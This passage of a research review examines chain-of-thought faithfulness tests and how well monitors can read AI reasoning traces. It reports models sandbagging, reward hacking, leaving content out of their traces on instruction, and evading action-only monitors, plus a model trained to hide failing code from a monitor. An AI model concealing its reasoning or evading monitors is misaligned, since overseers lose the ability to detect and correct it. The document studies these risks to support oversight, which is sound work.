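Researchers have continued to treat traces as explanations despite the critiques. In a July 2025 version of their paper, Barez and colleagues estimated that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chain of thought also treated it as a way to interpret models. The 2026 version described the criterion differently and put the share at 21.7%. Since the two criteria may not match, the difference is not evidence of a decline. The papers in the later sample appeared after the early critiques but before several later ones.

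### Proposers who are also critics

Many of the people who criticise these tests have also designed one. Ana Marasović, for example, co-wrote Bentham and colleagues' critique and, a year later, the FUR paper. FUR follows the earlier paper's suggestion to edit the weights and not just the text.

Parcalabescu and Frank published their critique and CC-SHAP in the same paper. A table in the paper compares the tests on three practical properties: whether scoring is automatic, whether the test works without labelled data, and whether it suits any task. CC-SHAP, the newest test in the table, has all three. The table omits whether a test can tell a faithful explanation from an unfaithful one, and CC-SHAP later did poorly at this.

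Pepa Atanasova and Isabelle Augenstein co-developed the counterfactual-edit test and co-wrote Sun and colleagues' comparison of metrics, which does not include that test. They also supervised Sun's thesis, and Yonatan Belinkov, who co-wrote the FUR paper, sat on the committee that assessed the thesis. Samuel Bowman and Ethan Perez co-wrote the first cue-test paper, Lanham and colleagues' paper and the 2025 study that reported a rate of 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

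Similarly, Zaman and Srivastava's critique of the cue test relies partly on the filler test, which they had validated in a study a month earlier.

Such overlap is normal in a small specialty, and it helps because people who have built a test know where the next one is likely to fail. Several of these authors published results that weakened their own proposals. But most of the critiques also introduce a new or repaired metric, which gives their authors a reason to show that the older ones fall short. Bentham and colleagues are an exception, because they also cast doubt on their own corrected score.

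### The 2019 dispute over attention

Researchers had a similar argument several years earlier about attention weights, the numbers inside a language model that determine how much it draws on each word of the input. Many people had read large weights as a sign of which words mattered. In 2019 Jain and Wallace argued against this in *Attention is not Explanation*, reporting that very different weights could often give the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation* that the actual weights could still be an explanation even if other weights would work, and that the answer depends on what one means by "explanation".

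The exchange over traces followed much the same course. Barez and colleagues circulated *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* in July 2025, and Zaman and Srivastava answered in December with *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* In both disputes, a strong negative claim drew a reply within about half a year, and the reply defended a limited use of the explanations and questioned the definition that claim relied on.

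The earlier dispute had no clear winner. In 2023, Parcalabescu and Frank still described the link between attention and importance as debated. Sun's July 2026 thesis lists attention weights among the ways to score input words and cites the same three 2019 papers as Parcalabescu and Frank, including Jain and Wallace's and Wiegreffe and Pinter's. If the dispute over omitted hints goes the same way, researchers will keep using cue tests with more careful wording but will not agree on whether an omission is unfaithful.

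The comparison with attention is limited because that argument was largely about how to interpret numbers that anyone with the model could read off exactly. Some disputes over traces are about whether a measurement works, which an experiment can settle. For example, Mitsuhashi and colleagues erased irrelevant sentences and settled one assumption behind FUR, that a changed answer must come from losing the targeted knowledge.

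### Rapid self-correction or no agreed standard

A favourable reading of these dates is that the field corrects itself quickly. Half of the seven proposals were critiqued within about nine months, and the paper making the critique often included a repair. The maintainers of FaithCoT-Bench corrected its documentation 18 days after someone reported an error.

Critics have revised their own claims too. The subtitle of *Two Regimes* originally included the claim "Behavioral Detection Fails Where Models Are Wrong", and the abstract reported that a wrong answer was a better sign of unfaithfulness than any purpose-built signal. After a judge model detected unfaithfulness better than wrong answers did, *Two Regimes* changed its subtitle to refer only to metric-based detection.

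Self-correction should also lead researchers to agree on which tests to stop using and what a replacement must show, but there is much less sign of that. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes one study that counts a trace as faithful only if the steps and the answer are both correct, and another that counts it as faithful if both are correct or both are wrong. Both rules conflict with Jacovi and Goldberg's 2020 principle that faithfulness does not depend on correctness. Under either rule, the correct spider trace would count as faithful even if the model had memorised the answer. If the model had actually reached 56 legs by counting eight legs per beetle, its trace would count as unfaithful under the first rule and faithful under the second.

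Researchers also disagree about which findings count against a metric. Bentham and colleagues treated a strong correlation between a score and accuracy as a reason to distrust the score. In November 2026, Liu and colleagues found that one component of their new unfaithfulness measure rose with the model's uncertainty about its answer, with correlations of 0.48 to 0.88. They presented this as a finding about reasoning, but it could also mean that the measure partly detects uncertainty. There is no accepted rule for which interpretation should take priority.

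Researchers introduce new metrics faster than they abandon old ones. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* introduced NLDD in February 2026, Wang and colleagues added another metric in September, and Liu and colleagues added a third in November. In *Lie to Me*, Young surveys earlier work and lists truncation, question decomposition, unlearning and human-labelled benchmarks as complementary methods, without ranking them. That is reasonable if they measure different properties, but it also allows each test to stay in use despite criticism.

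The second reading therefore fits the record better. Criticism comes quickly and often leads to better scoring, but it seldom settles whether a test is valid, because the field has no shared standard for validity. Wang and colleagues state that no gold metric exists when the model's true reasoning is unknown.

FaithCoT-Bench comes closest to such a standard. According to *Two Regimes*, it is probably the only benchmark in which experts have labelled individual traces for faithfulness. But its labelled data changed between the paper and the later release. The earlier labels are no longer public, so nobody outside the project can check how the change affects any test's results.

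## What the record implies for monitoring reasoning traces

Developers already have a second model read the reasoning traces of AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on their own, and flag signs of misconduct. The history of faithfulness tests seems to count against this practice:

1. Monitoring works only if traces reflect the model's reasoning.
2. Confidence that they do rests on faithfulness tests.
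3. Those tests keep failing.
4. Therefore confidence in monitoring lacks support.

The third premise is overstated. Critics revised or restricted most of the tests, and the clearest case for overturning one applies to only one use of the step-removal metric. Discrediting a test also removes evidence both for and against trusting traces. If the filler test can't show whether a model used its trace, a low score on it is no reason to distrust the trace. The first two premises face more serious objections.

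### Whether a monitor needs a faithful trace

Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, explain why OpenAI tracks monitorability instead of faithfulness. They consider full faithfulness too strict a requirement, and hard or impossible to measure. They define monitorability as whether a monitor can predict some property of an agent's behaviour, such as cheating, from the agent's trace or other internal state. In their example, an agent doing long multiplication knows that 2 × 2 = 4 and doesn't write it down. The trace is not completely faithful, but a monitor that also knows 2 × 2 = 4 can follow it.

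A faithful trace can also be useless to a monitor, as the string "8888 666 > 50 > C" would be to most readers. A trace is therefore monitorable only if it contains the relevant information and the monitor can understand it.

The multiplication example shows that some omissions are harmless, but only because the monitor can do the multiplication itself. A monitor cannot detect that a professor's hint changed the answer, or that an agent has a hidden goal, unless something in the trace reveals it. Guan and colleagues themselves call missing information of this kind a failure of faithfulness. So the first premise is too strong, but a monitor still needs the trace to be faithful about whatever it is meant to detect.

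### Tasks that need written reasoning

The design of the Transformer, which nearly all leading language models use, gives a reason to expect traces to contain important information on hard tasks. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from several AI companies and safety organisations, makes this argument. A Transformer processes each token through a fixed number of layers, and information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. A result from a late layer can reach an early one only if the model writes a token and reads it again. A long enough series of dependent steps must therefore pass through the text.

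Korbak and colleagues also claim that people can understand this text by default, because models learn from human language and tend to use words as people do. Unlike the first claim, which follows from the architecture, this is an observation about current models and could stop being true. The paper also distinguishes a model's need to write out its reasoning from its tendency to do so. A monitor can catch misconduct that a model writes down without needing to, but the model may stop writing it down.

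This distinction could explain many of the failures in cue tests, since a model can adopt a professor's answer without a long calculation. Emmons and co-workers argued in July 2025 that earlier failures all came from tasks that models could do without a trace, according to *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026). On such tasks the trace may rationalise an answer the model has already computed. Emmons and co-workers argued that the trace becomes monitorable when the model needs it, and their experiments found perfect or nearly perfect monitorability. METR's result with clues that a model has to work out in writing is consistent with this argument.

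Bürger and colleagues tested this argument on tasks that were hard but harmless. In one, Qwen3-8B chose among ten thyroid conditions using 22 facts about a patient. The researchers removed one fact at a time and sampled at least 1,000 traces with that fact and 1,000 without it. They counted the trace as necessary only if the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the right diagnosis without a trace, so the model could not have settled on that diagnosis before writing the trace.

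Even then, the traces almost never gave the patient's sex or an entry called "query on thyroxine" as a reason, though sex affected at least 19% of the right answers and the entry at least 24%. A judge model labeled what the traces gave as reasons, and its labels matched the researchers' own in 93% to 95% of cases.

A model may need to write down only part of a task. For example, it might convert laboratory values in writing but account for the patient's age silently. To check for this, the researchers left the earlier reasoning unchanged and inserted the missing fact at the point where the model had settled on its answer. This produced only about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry. Most of the influence therefore came through the reasoning itself, as in the nudging account, where a hint slightly biases many ordinary steps.

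Bürger and colleagues suggest that traces are monitorable only when a model has to write at length about what the monitor is looking for. Emmons and colleagues' tasks probably required this. If Bürger and colleagues are right, a monitor has a good chance of catching an elaborate plan but may miss a bias in diagnosis or hiring. The evidence comes from models with at most 31 billion parameters, and nobody has yet measured how much written reasoning dangerous behaviour requires. Korbak and colleagues also leave open whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning.

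### Measuring what an observer can predict

The second premise was closer to the truth in mid-2025, when Korbak and colleagues wrote that researchers were using faithfulness tests as a proxy for monitorability. They objected that the tests mostly use simple questions and do not separate a model's need to write out its reasoning from its tendency to do so. But some confidence in monitoring already came from other evidence. Models that exploited flaws in their training had written phrases such as "Let's hack" in their reasoning, and monitors given this text detected more misconduct than those given only the models' actions.

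Guan and colleagues introduced a direct measure in December 2025. Their evaluations ask a monitor three kinds of question:

- Intervention: did a change to the prompt, such as a hint, influence the answer?
- Process: did the model take a certain step, such as applying a particular theorem?
- Outcome: does the result have a certain property, such as cheating on a coding task?

The score, g-mean², is the product of two rates:

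g-mean² = (share of real cases that the monitor flags) × (share of other cases that it leaves alone).

A monitor that flags everything scores 0, because it never correctly leaves a case unflagged. One that flags half of all cases at random scores 0.25, so a score of 0.3 is hardly better than guessing.

In intervention tests, nobody knows which answers the hint influenced, so the first rate has to be estimated. Let p₀ be the rate of the hinted answer without the hint and p₁ the rate with it. The share of hinted answers that must be due to the hint is at least

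R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁.

If the monitor detects the hint's influence in a share π of the hinted answers, its sensitivity is π/R, capped at 1. As an invented example, suppose a model answers the spider question 30 times without the professor's hint and chooses B 3 times, then answers it 30 times with the hint and chooses B 15 times. R is then 0.8, so the hint must account for at least 12 of the 15 answers. A monitor that flags 9 of the 15 has a π of 0.6 and a sensitivity of 0.75. If it also does not flag 90% of the cases that the hint did not influence, its g-mean² is 0.75 × 0.9, or about 0.68.

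This improves on the cue test by accounting for answers that would have changed without the hint and by penalising false alarms. A safety team can also use the result directly, whether or not the trace meets any definition of faithfulness.

### A repair after four months

The new measure was also revised after Guan and colleagues reported a fault in their own scoring in April 2026. They had dropped every question on which the hint showed no positive effect, but with only 30 samples on each side, about half of the questions with no true effect appear to have a positive one by chance. Those questions stayed in, and the monitor lost points on them for failing to detect an influence that did not exist.

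One evaluation tested whether a monitor could detect sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. During a long run of reinforcement learning, the model mostly stopped sandbagging, so the score was measuring noise. This produced a false downward trend that made it look as if the model were learning to hide its reasons.

The repaired version uses about 60% of the samples for each question to check whether the effect is large enough to count, and the rest to calculate the score. This prevents the same lucky sample from both qualifying a question and inflating its result. OpenAI reports a score only if at least 10% of the questions qualify. Too few did from about step 600 of the training run, so the evaluation now gives no result for that part of the run. Cue tests also have too few qualifying questions when hints seldom change an answer.

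An outside critique came in October, ten months after the measure first appeared, about the typical wait for the faithfulness tests. Bürger and colleagues kept the formula for sensitivity but dropped the second rate, because intervention experiments rarely show which answers were not influenced. In the spider example, the hint accounts for at least 12 of the 15 answers, but nobody can say which ones, and it may also have affected some runs that ended in C.

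However, Bürger and colleagues acknowledge that without the second rate, a model could get a perfect score by naming every fact in the prompt as an influence. Siegel and colleagues found a similar fault in the counterfactual-edit test in 2024. An intervention score must therefore either rely on uncertain labels or reward models for listing influences indiscriminately. Process and outcome tests avoid this problem when the experimenter can check what happened, for example by running hidden tests on a program.

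The definition of "monitorability" is not settled. *Technical primer* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, defines it as how well we can tell what a system is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which AISI published the same day, defines it as the extent to which monitors can catch a system. A system could be easy to catch because its actions are obvious, even if its reasoning trace contained nothing useful.

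### Two proxies and a weakening safeguard

Some newer studies measure conditions that make monitoring possible. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published in November, measures how much a model can do without writing a trace and how well it can control what its trace contains. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect proxies. A model that can solve problems without a trace won't necessarily do so, and one that can change its trace when asked may never hide anything unprompted.

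The study found that improving a base model's text prediction, or changing its architecture in certain ways, can let it do more without a reasoning trace. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its trace. OpenAI expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

In March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* had reported more reassuring results. It tested 13 models on more than 13,000 tasks that paired a problem with an instruction about the trace, such as writing only in lower case. The leading models complied between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. Further training seemed to reduce this control. In one small model, reinforcement learning on maths cut it to less than a tenth of its earlier level. The effect may depend on the model and the training,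 so the November finding that reinforcement learning can increase control does not strictly contradict the March result. But anyone who had relied on that result to predict the effect of more training would have had to reconsider within eight months.

AISI's December findings are consistent with OpenAI's. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in the technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties that monitorability depends on are weakening, some faster than they had expected. In *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？*, the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (2026) gives some of the figures. Without written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best model tested solved problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes.

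Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their traces when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use. In a simulated test where the monitor was given only the models' actions, recent models avoided detection more often than earlier ones. AISI still considers monitoring useful, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

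These results could change, as the March ones did. But they come from two organisations and several kinds of measurement, so a fault in one score is unlikely to explain them all. Astra also scored lower on monitorability than earlier models in OpenAI's standard evaluations, according to the system card quoted in the forum post *Astra is hard to monitor*.

The trend also weakens the best reply to the original argument. That reply relies on tasks that a model can't do without writing, and the number of such tasks shrinks as models improve at silent reasoning. Korbak and colleagues foresaw this in 2025. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, December 2026) collects evidence that models' ability to work without a reasoning trace rises reliably as base models get better at predicting text. Since developers want better base models anyway, they may lose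 monitorability without deciding to give it up.

### Training traces to be more informative

Developers could try to train models to be easier to monitor. The obvious method is to reward a model when a monitor judges it correctly, but earlier attempts produced only limited and inconsistent gains, and the method gives the model a particular monitor to fool. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, instead reward a trace for carrying information about the output that follows it, without using a monitor or labels of good or bad behaviour.

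For each prompt x, the model writes n traces, each with its own output. The reward for trace zᵢ and its output oᵢ is

rᵢ = (1/|oᵢ|) · [log p(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log(average over all n traces z of p(oᵢ | x, z))],

where |oᵢ| is the length of the output in tokens. Suppose the output is the single token C. If a trace that counts the legs gives C a probability of 0.8, and the average over all the traces is 0.5, the reward is log(0.8/0.5), or 0.47. A trace that says only "Let me think carefully" and leaves C at 0.5 earns nothing. The training concentrates on the least informative traces. It also penalises changes in which output follows from a given trace, to discourage the model from inventing a private code.

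In one experiment, the researchers first trained GPT-OSS-120B to write shorter traces, which left out reasoning that a monitor might need. On a set of science questions, a judge model's score for coverage and readability fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. The new training recovered 56% of this small loss, or less than 0.2 points, and kept 80% of the reduction in length. On competition maths, it recovered 24% of the loss.

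Another experiment used a smaller model that researchers had deliberately trained to conceal from a monitor that its programs failed hidden tests. The last column shows Guan and colleagues' product, calculated from the published rates.

| Version of the model | Failures caught (%) | False alarms (%) | g-mean² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new training | 1.4 | 2.9 | 0.01 |
| New training with the penalty | 37.4 | 3.9 | 0.36 |
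| New training without the penalty | 54.5 | 20.1 | 0.44 |

Rewarding longer traces alone raised detection to only 3.9%, so length explains little of the gain. Anwar and colleagues prefer the version with the penalty because false alarms stay rare and the model writes more programs that really work. However, the version without the penalty scores higher on g-mean², so a developer who selected models by that score alone would choose the one with five times as many false alarms.

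Training on a score can always raise the score without improving the property it is meant to measure. A trace that drafts the whole output in advance is highly informative about that output, but may not show why the model chose it. The judge that scores coverage may, like a human rater, be measuring plausibility. The penalty discourages a private code but does not rule one out. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) summarises its result as traces becoming more consistent with outputs across settings. This could happen because the traces reveal more about the model's behaviour, or because the model changes its behaviour to suit a more innocent trace. The paper calls these two routes revelation and replacement, and the training does not inherently favour either.

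The researchers also wanted to avoid teaching models to write traces that look open while the models can still selectively conceal their reasoning. They say no training objective can guarantee this. On the science questions, they found no meaningful increase in the model's control over its trace. This result is encouraging, but it covers one model and one kind of task.

A developer could guard against gains that raise scores without improving the traces by keeping some tests out of training. If a model is trained on the information reward and its traces also help with process questions left out of training, the gain is harder to dismiss. Those questions become somewhat less useful once developers use them to choose between training methods, because the choice favours whatever scores well on them.

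### What each score allows a developer to claim

A faithfulness score, a monitorability score and a detection rate answer different questions, and none of them can stand in for another.

| Score | Claim it can support | Claim that does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness score | On these questions, this share of traces acknowledged the hint, or this share of answers depended on the trace | The traces show how the model reasons in general |
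| Monitorability score | This monitor could predict this property from these traces | It could predict other properties, or the same one if the model tried to hide it |
| Detection rate | The monitor caught this share of known misconduct, with this rate of false alarms | It will catch the same share in real use, or the trace was what made the difference |

DeepSeek-R1's 39% score in a cue test doesn't show how often a monitor would miss sabotage. Scores from tests that alter the trace are even less useful for estimating that rate.

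A monitorability score depends on both the model and the monitor. A stronger monitor may be able to interpret traces that a weaker one can't, so a higher score may reflect a better monitor rather than a more transparent model. The developer has to report the model, the monitor, the property being monitored and the tasks. The score also provides little information about traces where the monitor is unsure or the model is wrong, and judge models were noticeably worse at spotting unfaithful traces when the answer was wrong.

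A developer who claims that traces help monitors needs to compare detection rates with and without them. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) did this and found that access to GPT-5's traces raised the share of unauthorised side tasks that monitors caught by more than 50 percentage points. The gain for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was much smaller. METR had only summaries of Claude's reasoning, and monitors already caught Claude very often from its actions alone. A small gain can therefore mean that the traces contain little useful information or that detection from actions alone left little room for improvement.

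False alarms matter most when misconduct is rare. Suppose one run in 1,000 involves misconduct, and apply the rates from Anwar and colleagues' experiment to 100,000 runs. With the penalty, the monitor would catch 37 of the 100 bad runs and raise about 3,900 false alarms, so roughly one alarm in 105 would be real. Without the penalty, it would catch about 55 but raise some 20,000 false alarms, so about one alarm in 370 would be real. Whether these rates are acceptable depends on what follows an alarm. Korbak and colleagues point out that a monitor with many false alarms can still be useful if the model can easily try again, but few organisations could have people review 20,000 runs.

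None of the scores can show that a model with a harmless-looking trace is safe. Korbak and colleagues warn that when a model can do a task without writing out its reasoning, a benign trace is not strong evidence of safety. A trace that openly describes misconduct is much better evidence than one that mentions none, because investigators can check the description against the model's actions. It is still not proof, since a model may write about a plan and never carry it out.

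### What sceptics and users of traces recommend

Barez and colleagues distrust traces as explanations but support their continued use for communication and monitoring. They ask researchers and developers not to rely on a trace alone to interpret a model, to test faithfulness rigorously, and to report the results alongside any claim based on traces.

They also match a different check to each kind of failure. A tester can find hidden biases by changing the prompt, and a careful reader can spot a silently corrected error because the steps contradict each other. They consider a trace with such an error partially useful, since the answer is right even though the stated reasoning is wrong. Only someone with access to the model's internals can find a hidden shortcut behind a coherent trace. A hospital that uses a closed model could therefore make the first two checks itself but would depend on the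 developer for the third.

Korbak and colleagues want to rely on traces as one safeguard among several. They ask developers to agree on standard evaluations, publish the results and limitations in system cards, and consider monitorability when they train and release models. If monitorability falls during training, for example, a developer might go back to an earlier version of the model. They would also accept a small fall in return for a large improvement in alignment. They make no recommendation on whether to show traces to users, because public scrutiny could push developers to train traces to look safe.

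Some of this has become practice. OpenAI includes monitorability results in its system cards, has added them to older cards, and says it aims to avoid strong training pressure on the traces themselves. Under the European Union's code of practice for AI, developers file the requested reports with the EU's AI Office, according to *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026). Draganover asks all leading developers to go further and publish, as OpenAI has, how much their models can do without a reasoning trace as their base models improve.

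The two groups disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest, and Yoshua Bengio is an author of both papers. Both groups accept that traces omit things but are still worth reading. The main difference is that Barez and colleagues worry more about a doctor or judge trusting a convincing trace, while Korbak and colleagues worry more about developers losing a useful safeguard through carelessness. A developer can act on both concerns by monitoring traces without presenting them to users as explanations.

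Neither paper sets a threshold for when a trace is good enough to rely on. Korbak and colleagues list this as an open question and note that a monitor's accuracy does not answer it, because the greatest risk may come from a person or model trying to avoid detection. Until developers set a threshold in advance, a published fall like Astra's can inform a decision about releasing a model but cannot by itself count against release.
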